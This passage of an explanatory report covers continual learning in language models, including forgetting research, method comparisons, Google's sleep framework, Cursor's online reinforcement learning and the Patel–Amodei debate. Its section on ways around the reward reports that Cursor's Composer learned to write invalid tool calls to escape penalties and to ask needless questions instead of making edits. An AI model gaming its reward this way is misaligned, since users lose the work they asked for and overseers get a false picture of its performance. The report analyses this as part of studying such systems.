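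Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning for the same performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that it trains a model on answers the model has just produced. It therefore mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, while ordinary fine-tuning uses answers from elsewhere, which may be very different. To check that divergence from the original model mattered, rather than reinforcement learning as such, they calculated the labels that would solve the digit task with the least divergence. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

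O'Neill and colleagues' distillation results fit this explanation, since the on-policy versions did better than the off-policy one. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples did better still, so on-policy training can't be the only thing that matters. Varied examples may have changed the model's outputs less than repeated statements did, but to test that, one would have to compare updates with the same divergence.

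The result is also more useful for skills than for new facts, because reinforcement learning can only reward good answers if the model sometimes produces them. A model can stumble on the solution to a mathematics problem, but it will almost never guess that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a large change on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

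### False answers after learning new facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model give more false answers about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions about real people, places and organizations. They asked the model each question 170 times in different ways, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

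The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower. A simple formula described the relationship:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

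Here accuracy is in percent, k is the share of training examples that the model already knew and has now fitted, and u is the share that it didn't know and has now learned. When half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell by 4.2 points from the best stopping point to the fiftieth pass through the training data.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. The model also got worse at kinds of question missing from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of organizations.

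Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. They also tested replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Long training then no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, although it answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions. The study covers one model and short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and other kinds of answers.

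In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as which universities were common. Their progress then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. After the stall, the models began to learn facts about individuals, and at the same time began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in their training data.

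A model in this state starts with confident errors about new people, which it has to unlearn before it can learn the right answers. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

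The harm came late in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, once the model had learned the new facts, but it came first in Zucchet and colleagues'. Gekhman and colleagues' model was far larger and had trained on a wide range of real text, which may have protected it early on, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. The timing matters in practice because stopping early would help a model whose losses come late but would be the worst choice for one whose losses come first.

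### Comparing theory with the experiments

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, worked out mathematically how a model learns new facts after pretraining. They used a transformer with a single layer, simple enough to calculate what training does to its weights. In this model, each token has weights that link it to possible answers. Training moves these weights toward values that depend on how often the token and each answer occur together in the current data. Leaving out random fluctuations, the distance that remains after T steps is roughly

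$$e_T \approx (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\,e_0$$

where e₀ is the distance at the start and λ reflects how strongly the data pull on the weight. If ηλ is 0.01, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 500 steps. The final weights therefore depend only on the new data, and old facts that don't appear in it eventually disappear. The theory implies that a penalty on changing important weights only slows this down, whereas replay changes the values that the weights approach.

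This agrees with McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, in which the network completely forgot the old sums, and with the sharp forgetting that Wang and colleagues found in larger models trained on invented biographies. O'Neill and colleagues' 46% doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory describes the result of long training and they usually trained for only 24 steps on each fact. Stopping training partway would also explain the traces of forgotten facts.

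The theory also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, that varied biographies make facts easier to use. The theory predicts that a model relies less on a word that appears with many different answers. When the wording varies, each phrase appears with more people and answers, so the model relies more on the person's name.

The theory doesn't directly address O'Neill and colleagues' more surprising finding, that variety in later facts protects earlier ones, but it might extend to that finding. If a repeated statement ties common question words to the newest answer, those words would bring up that answer even when the question is about something else.

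Researchers agree less about where in a model the damage occurs. Transformers combine attention, which controls how much each token influences the processing of others, with feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table. Wang and colleagues assume that attention changes much more slowly than the weights that store facts. Zucchet and colleagues' results support this. Attention in their models stayed stable while knowledge collapsed, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention.

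In O'Neill and colleagues' test of overlapping updates, however, training changed only the attention weights. Without the penalty, the model ended up with 44.4% accuracy on earlier facts, almost the same as the 45.6% it reached when training also changed the feed-forward layers. Facts can evidently be overwritten without changing the feed-forward layers, so protecting those layers alone would not be enough to stop forgetting.

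## Comparisons of methods for continual learning

*HERD* (2026), which proposes a new method for continual learning, sorts existing methods by where they store what the model has learned. They can store it in all of the model's weights, a small set of weights, a compressed form of context, or written notes. The wholesale firm's assistant must both add new procedures and replace outdated ones, and a method that does one well may do the other badly.

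### How the methods work

Replay mixes old training data into the new, so that training keeps lowering the loss on both. Suppose the firm trains its assistant on B tokens a month and gives a share α of them to the newest procedures. If it divides the rest equally, each earlier month gets this many tokens in month t:

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,B}{t-1}$$

With α at one half, 50% of June's training data would be June's procedures, and 10% would come from each month from January to May. Developers can use replay in fine-tuning or in continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on a large body of new text using its original pretraining method.

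For each existing table of weights W, LoRA trains two much thinner tables and adds their product:

$$W' = W + s\,UV$$

Here U has r columns, V has r rows, and s scales the change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while U and V together contain about 1 million when r is 128. Sparse memory fine-tuning is more selective. It works on models that have many memory slots but use only a few for each input, and it trains only those few.

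In self-distillation, a model learns to match the outputs of another version of itself. One form, SDFT, uses the model from the end of the previous training stage as the teacher. This keeps the new version's behavior closer to the old one's, which preserves old skills but may also preserve outdated beliefs.

Online reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training. GRPO, a widely used method, gives the model several attempts at each question and compares each score r with the mean and standard deviation of the group:

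$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Compression methods reduce the resources a model needs to use a long text. A transformer computes intermediate values for every token in its prompt. Cartridges, one such method, replaces the values for a long text with a much shorter set. The model writes practice questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the shorter set, but not the model's weights, until the model responds as if the full text were in its prompt. In-place test-time training changes some of the model's weights as it processes an input, then resets them before the next one.

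The remaining methods leave the model's weights unchanged and have it revise its own instructions. GEPA rewrites the system prompt, the instructions that come before every request, and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of short entries, which it adds, keeps or drops individually. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) describes the common safeguard of accepting a new prompt only if it scores higher on both the current training examples and a separate validation set. But both sets come from the current stage, so this check can't detect damage to earlier tasks. The paper also notes that prompts can fill up with rules for particular cases, which leaves less room for new requirements.

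### New domains

The broadest comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning, GEPA, ACE, SDFT, GRPO, Cartridges, in-place test-time training, and SDPO, which trains a model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.

The paper distinguishes changes in what it calls space, where the model encounters new domains, from changes over time, where the task stays the same but the facts or conditions change.

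To test the methods on new domains, the researchers trained the model on 500 examples of using software tools, then 500 financial questions and then 500 biology questions. GEPA raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40% during the financial stage, but performance fell almost to its starting level after the biology stage. ACE also improved and then declined. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above those of the untrained model.

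Performance with cartridges and in-place test-time training mostly stayed flat or got worse, even though at every stage the researchers also gave these two methods the material from all earlier stages. The other methods got no such replay.

The model's weights never changed, so GEPA's decline doesn't mean that the model lost any financial knowledge. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt revised to require a single letter, as the biology questions did, could therefore ruin the financial score. The firm could avoid much of this by saving a separate prompt for each kind of work, if it could tell which one a request needed.

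SDFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. Ordinary fine-tuning used bare answers of about 5 to 30 tokens, while SDFT used responses of more than 200 tokens, and this richer training text may account for part of the advantage. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples retained more than distillation did with the same prompts.

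The tests were also small, with 50 questions on tools, 128 on finance and 68 on biology. A score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the large differences between methods are reliable.

### Facts that change

To test how the model handles changing facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three stages, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy. They then tested it on 50 changed facts and on 50 that had stayed the same throughout.

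GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones. Its largest gain was 6.2 points, or about three of the 50 test facts.

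GEPA's lead may be partly an artifact of how it selected prompts. Its search kept the prompts that scored best on the validation set of changed facts, and the paper lists no separate set of changed facts for the final scores.

Many of the test facts were also flawed. One item accepted only Buenos Aires as São Paulo's twin city, although São Paulo has several. The researchers made a cleaner version of the test that kept only facts with a single checkable answer, removed cosmetic edits and gave partial credit. On this version, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

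Most of the evidence that distillation corrupts unchanged facts disappears with better data. The finding that distillation is poor at replacing outdated facts holds for SDFT but not for SDPO, which the paper also counts as distillation.

The methods that updated the model's own weights, apart from test-time training, made only one pass over the 500 facts, in about 16 steps. O'Neill and colleagues usually used more steps than that for a single fact. So the test shows which methods work quickly, and some of the methods that failed might succeed with more training.

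GRPO's success is harder to explain, because GRPO can't reward a new fact that the model never guesses. The training may have made the model better at guessing plausible answers, or at giving them in the expected form. Reinforcement learning still has the best record here on changing facts, but this isn't good evidence that it could teach the assistant an arbitrary new refund limit.

### Weak signals and chains of actions

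In another test, the data contained almost no reliable signal for the model to learn from. The model used a company's annual report to predict whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and tested it on every year in the range after each year's training.

Training with GRPO made predictions worse for both past and future years. Share prices move for many reasons unrelated to the report, so a good prediction often scores zero and a bad one scores a point. GRPO then makes the bad prediction more likely. ACE fitted past years better but failed on later ones, and GEPA produced only generic advice on financial analysis.

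SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future years. The paper takes this as a sign that distillation accumulates weak signals steadily. But by the end, 2020 was the only future year left, with 50 test reports. A model guessing at random would get 62% or more of them right about 6% of the time. Cartridges was steadier, at 55% to 58% on both past and future years.

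Written guidance did better when tasks built on one another. In one chain of tasks, an agent had to create a label in Gmail, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on three-step Gmail chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. But the researchers set no chains aside for testing, so the playbook may have contained advice drawn from the same chains it was tested on.

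They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by larger models. Without this training, it completed no chains of three or more steps. Afterwards, it completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

A longer context window didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a million-token window, completed 7% of three-step Gmail chains without any added learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a window about an eighth as long, completed 30%. The two models differ in other ways too, but a window long enough to hold the earlier steps evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well.

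### Keeping notes accurate

Anthropic tested notes that models write for themselves with the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players earn badges as they progress. Qubit's Hungarian report *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the results. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters of notes and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four badges.

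Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, so its notes soon went out of date, and it once spent 17 consecutive steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 mostly recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, which it couldn't recover by looking at the screen. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general, so the difference in badges doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

A second test kept the notes folder the same. A Claude model had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so it wrongly concluded that it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times and went back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which the model checks its notes against the full log between sessions. The model corrected the entry and, when it resumed, crossed the mountain in just under 2,000 steps. This single example shows that one wrong note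 can cause lasting problems and that a system can correct it without training.

According to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can let dreaming change an agent's stored memory automatically or review the changes first. The wholesale firm would probably want to review them, since a wrong refund rule in memory would affect every later refund.

Notes can also be a first stage before training. In *HERD*, software around the model selects which experience to train into the weights, updates a small set of the weights through self-distillation, and limits how much each update can change the model.

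### Monthly updates on web text

The July 2026 comparison had at most six training stages. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built *TiC-LM*, a benchmark with 113 successive updates, from 114 monthly collections of web pages dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the longest runs, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion for each later month.

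The baseline was a series of seven models trained from scratch, about one every two years. The series took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, compared with 440 billion for the continual runs. The table below gives each plan's loss minus that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower values are better, and a negative value means the plan did better than that model.

| Training plan | Web text, earlier months | Web text, current month | PyTorch manuals, current | Mathematics answers, current |
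|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Half old text, half new | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| Equal shares for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.119 | −0.025 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.057 | −0.028 |

Without replay, the model was best on current web text but forgot much of the older text. Giving every month an equal share of the training data prevented the forgetting but included too little new material, less than 1% of the training tokens by the last update. The best compromise was to use replayed data for half of the training and make the training steps smaller each month. This almost matched periodic retraining on earlier months and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less compute.

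Periodic retraining still averaged higher across 22 standard tests of general ability, at 50.6% compared with 49.3% for that plan. The compute figure also doesn't account for storing the old text.

Replay works less well for subjects that change quickly. PyTorch, a programming library, came out in 2016, so earlier text contains nothing about it, and replay made the model worse at predicting PyTorch's manuals. Answers to mathematics questions go out of date much more slowly, and replay helped with those. The wholesale firm would have the same problem with its refund limit, because replaying January's manual would keep training the assistant on the old figure. The firm would have to remove outdated rules from the material it replays.

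Li and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the model. A penalty on changing the weights most important to earlier months reduced the extra loss on old text from 0.082 to 0.055. Another, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version, made no difference. These results fit Wang and colleagues' theory that such penalties only slow forgetting.

On facts from Wikipedia, models trained without replay did about as well as the others, even on facts that hadn't changed. Later web pages repeat many old facts, so training on them already provides some replay.

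Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, relied on this repetition. They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They did not deliberately add old data, but 60% to 70% of the pages came from addresses already visited in earlier collections. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news.

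Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their original cutoff, and five improved on questions about events before it. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original. But the models also forgot a good deal, which these averages do not show. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo 2 7B gained correct answers on 26.0% of questions and lost them on 9.3%. Across all the training settings, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained, and no setting produced large gains without losses.

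Some of the improvement may reflect skill at the test format. On multiple-choice questions about the same period, OLMo 2 7B gained only 2.0 points overall, compared with 16.7 on the true-or-false questions.

LoRA did nearly as well as training all the weights when its rank, r, was large enough. On events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.534 with LoRA at r = 256 and 0.540 with all the weights trained, up from 0.484 before either update. LoRA saved memory but not time. The comparison covered only a single update, so it provides little evidence about whether many LoRA updates in a row would interfere with one another.

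The researchers didn't compare their updates with retraining from scratch, so the 2.6-fold saving in TiC-LM remains the relevant estimate of cost.

### Google's sleep framework

On October 27, 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a method that alternates between taking in new material and storing it more permanently. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The method builds on Hope, an earlier Google design whose layers update at different rates. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports tests of Hope with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

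In Hope, fast layers take in recent material and slow layers hold what should last. An update to a fast layer can overwrite what it holds, so the system first copies that knowledge into a slower layer. During a sleep phase, it takes these steps:

1. It calculates the fast layer's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the next slower layer.
3. It trains only those weights, until the model with the pending update behaves like the model without it. This combines distillation with a reward for continuing the old model's text in the same way.
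4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast layer, so that they are free for new material.
5. It has the model generate practice text, sometimes using randomly chosen parts of the network in order to combine unrelated knowledge. It selects some of this text, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each piece, and rewards the model for pieces that improved the copy.

Google also calls the last step dreaming, but unlike Anthropic's process it changes weights instead of notes.

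The method doesn't let a model redesign itself, despite its name. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set. The unused weights can be present from the start, but then they would eventually run out.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three levels of storage, it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. With ordinary fine-tuning or Cartridges, the model forgot at least one language badly.

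In another test, the model answered questions about passages after they were removed from the prompt. With 200 passages, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 46.2%, compared with 43.2% for SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data. Without the dreaming step, accuracy was 36.2%, so most of the gain came from generating practice text, an idea the framework takes from SEAL. The model learned all 200 passages in a single run, so the test didn't measure learning in sequence.

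On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on one set of problems and from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. Leaving out the extra weights lowered these scores by only about one point. In a test of visual puzzles, the framework solved 80% and SEAL solved 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, so this difference amounts to less than one puzzle.

The translation result is the best evidence for the framework because it tests forgetting directly and compares several methods, but it covers only two languages.

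### Editing weights directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a November preprint, an open model with 27 billion parameters examined its own mistakes in mathematics and edited some of its weights without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) had found no independent replication by November 26.

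### Larger models and longer sequences

Replay is the only method with good evidence from a long sequence of updates. It reduced forgetting over 113 rounds in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the ranking of methods was similar at both sizes. The July 2026 comparison ranked methods over three to six stages, mostly on one model, so its rankings may not hold for larger models or longer periods.

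Larger model size could help or hinder continual learning. Without replay, the larger TiC-LM model forgot slightly less than the smaller one. Öncel and colleagues found that models originally trained on more text per parameter tended to learn less from new text, although the largest Llama model was an exception. Many developers now train models on far more text per parameter than they would under the 2022 rule, which might make those models harder to update.

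Repeated self-distillation may also harm performance on unfamiliar problems. Behrouz and colleagues cite work by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues in which self-distillation on mathematics lowered that performance by up to 40%. The teacher had extra information in its prompt, so it expressed little uncertainty, and the student learned to do the same. This happened in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, the main model in the July 2026 comparison.

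## Deployed systems that learn from use

Researchers supplied the training data in the experiments described so far. A product with millions of users also generates data when people accept, undo or complain about the model's work. The most detailed account of training on such feedback comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. The company reported the results itself, and its posts don't include sample sizes or margins of error.

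### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people want.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

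$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and any further edits it leads to.

This kind of training needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version to users and collect new data before the next update. Each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

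The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss, so the model seems to have learned mainly when to suggest nothing.

### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole programming tasks. Before release, Cursor trains Composer in simulated programming environments. The computer that runs the code is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on real use.

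Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version, releases it if the tests show no significant decline, and begins again. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is training.

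Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits by the improved version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest. For example, if users had previously kept 80% of edits, a 2.28% relative increase would raise that to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles this took, so the gain from each is unknown.

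### Two ways around the reward

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The model reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions to other software. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

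The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit earned 1 point, a rejected edit lost 1, and a question earned 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept would average −0.2 points, so asking a question would score better. Composer's rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

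Tab also gets a reward of zero when it does nothing, but in its case this is intended, because the programmer can keep typing. When Composer does nothing, a user who asked it to fix a program still needs the fix.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, cheating only raises the score, whereas people notice when their work isn't done. But Cursor found the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and the reward would have kept encouraging them. Composer also usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a habit that pleases users at first but causes faults a month later would be much harder to detect this way.

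### One set of weights for everyone

Cursor's loop changes how the model behaves for all users. It doesn't give the model a lasting store of what one user has taught it. Suppose the wholesale firm employs ten programmers who together send 4,000 Tab requests a day. They would account for one request in 100,000. If they had an unusual way of naming files, their rejections would barely affect the shared weights. If the rejections did have a noticeable effect, the model would start suggesting the same unusual names to everyone else.

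Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that such systems work only because they pool so much data. Updating weights takes many examples, so every successful product of this kind has taught its model the same thing across millions of users. A person may be able to learn from a single session that contains too little data to train a better model. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would be closer to what the wholesale firm needs.

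Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to run. A chip has to load the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use each load for all the requests it is processing with those weights. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips efficiently. One person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing per request. The wholesale firm could avoid most of this extra computing with LoRA, because its small set of added weights can run on top of weights shared with other customers.

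Cursor's engineers also decide what counts as success and step in when the model exploits the reward. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it is solving. Composer's data come from real experience, but Cursor has defined the problem.

### New versions, search and memory

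Jain says most other developers train on fixed datasets or on work by paid labelers and release a new model every few months. A new version usually has a later training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The public may not get the model until some time after the cutoff. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June.

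Even Cursor relies heavily on training before release. It attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5, from May 2026, to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Between versions, the model gets new information through its prompt, which can include web search results, as in ChatGPT and Gemini, or stored records, such as Claude's memory of earlier chats. If customs law changed, the wholesale firm's assistant could find the new rule by searching the web, and the next version might learn it in training. If the firm changed its refund limit, the assistant would have the new limit only if someone put it in the prompt, a memory file or a document the assistant could search.

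Researchers proposed several ways to go further in autumn 2026, including Google's sleep framework and the preprint in which a model edited its own weights. The Rio Times reports that each session in that preprint started from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate across sessions. The newspaper also describes a November blog post by MIT researchers in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small seems more likely to have brought out skill the model already had than to have taught it mathematics.

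All of this is research, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that any frontier developer had released a general assistant that updates its weights to remember what each user teaches it.

### Skills that can't be practised in a simulator

Patel argued in 2025 that models can't build up context at work the way an employee does. In his June 2026 essay, he addresses the main alternative, which is to train models on millions of checkable tasks before release and rely on the resulting general skills to carry over to new jobs.

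Patel argues that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a programming project, have a model try the same change in each, and reinforce the successful attempts. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. He thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary computer programs than to code, although checking whether an order went through is just as easy as checking code. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but so far this has taken a lot of labor.

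Starting a business or winning a court case is even harder to practise. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Models would have to learn such skills from a small amount of real experience. Patel estimates that running models for users takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power, yet doing so does almost nothing to improve the models.

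Patel suggests on-policy self-distillation as one way to train what a model learns in a session into its weights. The evidence is mixed, since models trained this way retained fewer of O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts than models given ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Distillation might work better for skills, which Patel mainly has in mind, but the translation and mathematics tests of Google's framework are still very different from running a business.

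### Coding as a test case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees that the problem is so important. In *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, a Big Technology Podcast episode recorded no later than July 2025, he said that 10 million Nobel laureates who could no longer absorb anything new would be limited but would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He also said that continual learning may prove easier than it looks, because reasoning had seemed a fundamental obstacle two years earlier and reinforcement learning then largely overcame it.

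In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei used programming as his main example. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that users of its coding tool seldom complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because code is a detailed record of earlier work. Amodei thought this supported his own point. He argued that if a model can read the code and then do the job, it has learned from its prompt what a new employee might take six months to learn.

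Both could be right about programming. They disagree about how much of the knowledge used in other jobs is written down or could be. Patel's example is video editing, in which his editors gradually learn his taste and what his audience likes. Amodei expects a capable model to learn this from past edits, viewers' comments and conversations with the staff. At the wholesale firm, such a model could probably learn the refund rules from the manual and a few questions. It might have more trouble learning which suppliers' promises to believe if the staff can't explain how they tell.

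Amodei's evidence about productivity also comes mostly from his own company's experience. Patel brought up a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that commercial pressure would make it hard for Anthropic to fool itself like this. The tools have improved since then, but the study is still a reason to be careful with reports from users.

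### How the predictions stand

Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, or by early 2028 at the latest. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With less than a month of the year left, this has not happened in any form that researchers generally accept. In August, Patel still described continual learning as something yet to come. In September, Patel asked three researchers what technical problem might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalization combined with a failure to solve continual learning, although he thought this unlikely.

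Douglas's wording leaves some room for argument. Models write better notes than they did a year earlier, and Anthropic's agents can now correct those notes between sessions. That might satisfy someone who wants an assistant that remembers a refund limit, but it wouldn't satisfy Patel, who doubts that a model can learn a new skill from notes.

### Long context as a substitute

If a model can learn within its prompt, a long enough prompt might hold everything an employee learns in six months. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can equal days of human learning and that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning in context "may just be enough". In the 2025 interview, he said that nothing prevents contexts of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He calls longer contexts an engineering problem.

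Keeping months of work in a model's prompt would take a lot of memory. Patel notes that in Llama 3 70B, an older open model, the intermediate values for the prompt take up 320 kilobytes per token. He has suggested that six months of work might need 10 million to 100 million tokens, which would take up 3.2 to 32 terabytes for one user, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the model's weights. Newer designs need less memory per token, but a job that involves watching things could need many more tokens, since an hour of video takes about a million.

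Patel calculates that Llama stores 35 million times more information per token in context than in its weights. This overstates the difference because the model calculates the stored values from the text, and one token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The stored values do take up that much memory, but much of it holds results that the model could recalculate.

A model must also make good use of a long prompt. Amodei said that performance can decline when a model is trained on short contexts and then run on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. If Amodei is right, training on longer contexts would fix the decline. Until then, a model with a long context window may still use long prompts poorly, as the Gmail tests in the July 2026 comparison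 showed.

### Rising scores with fixed weights

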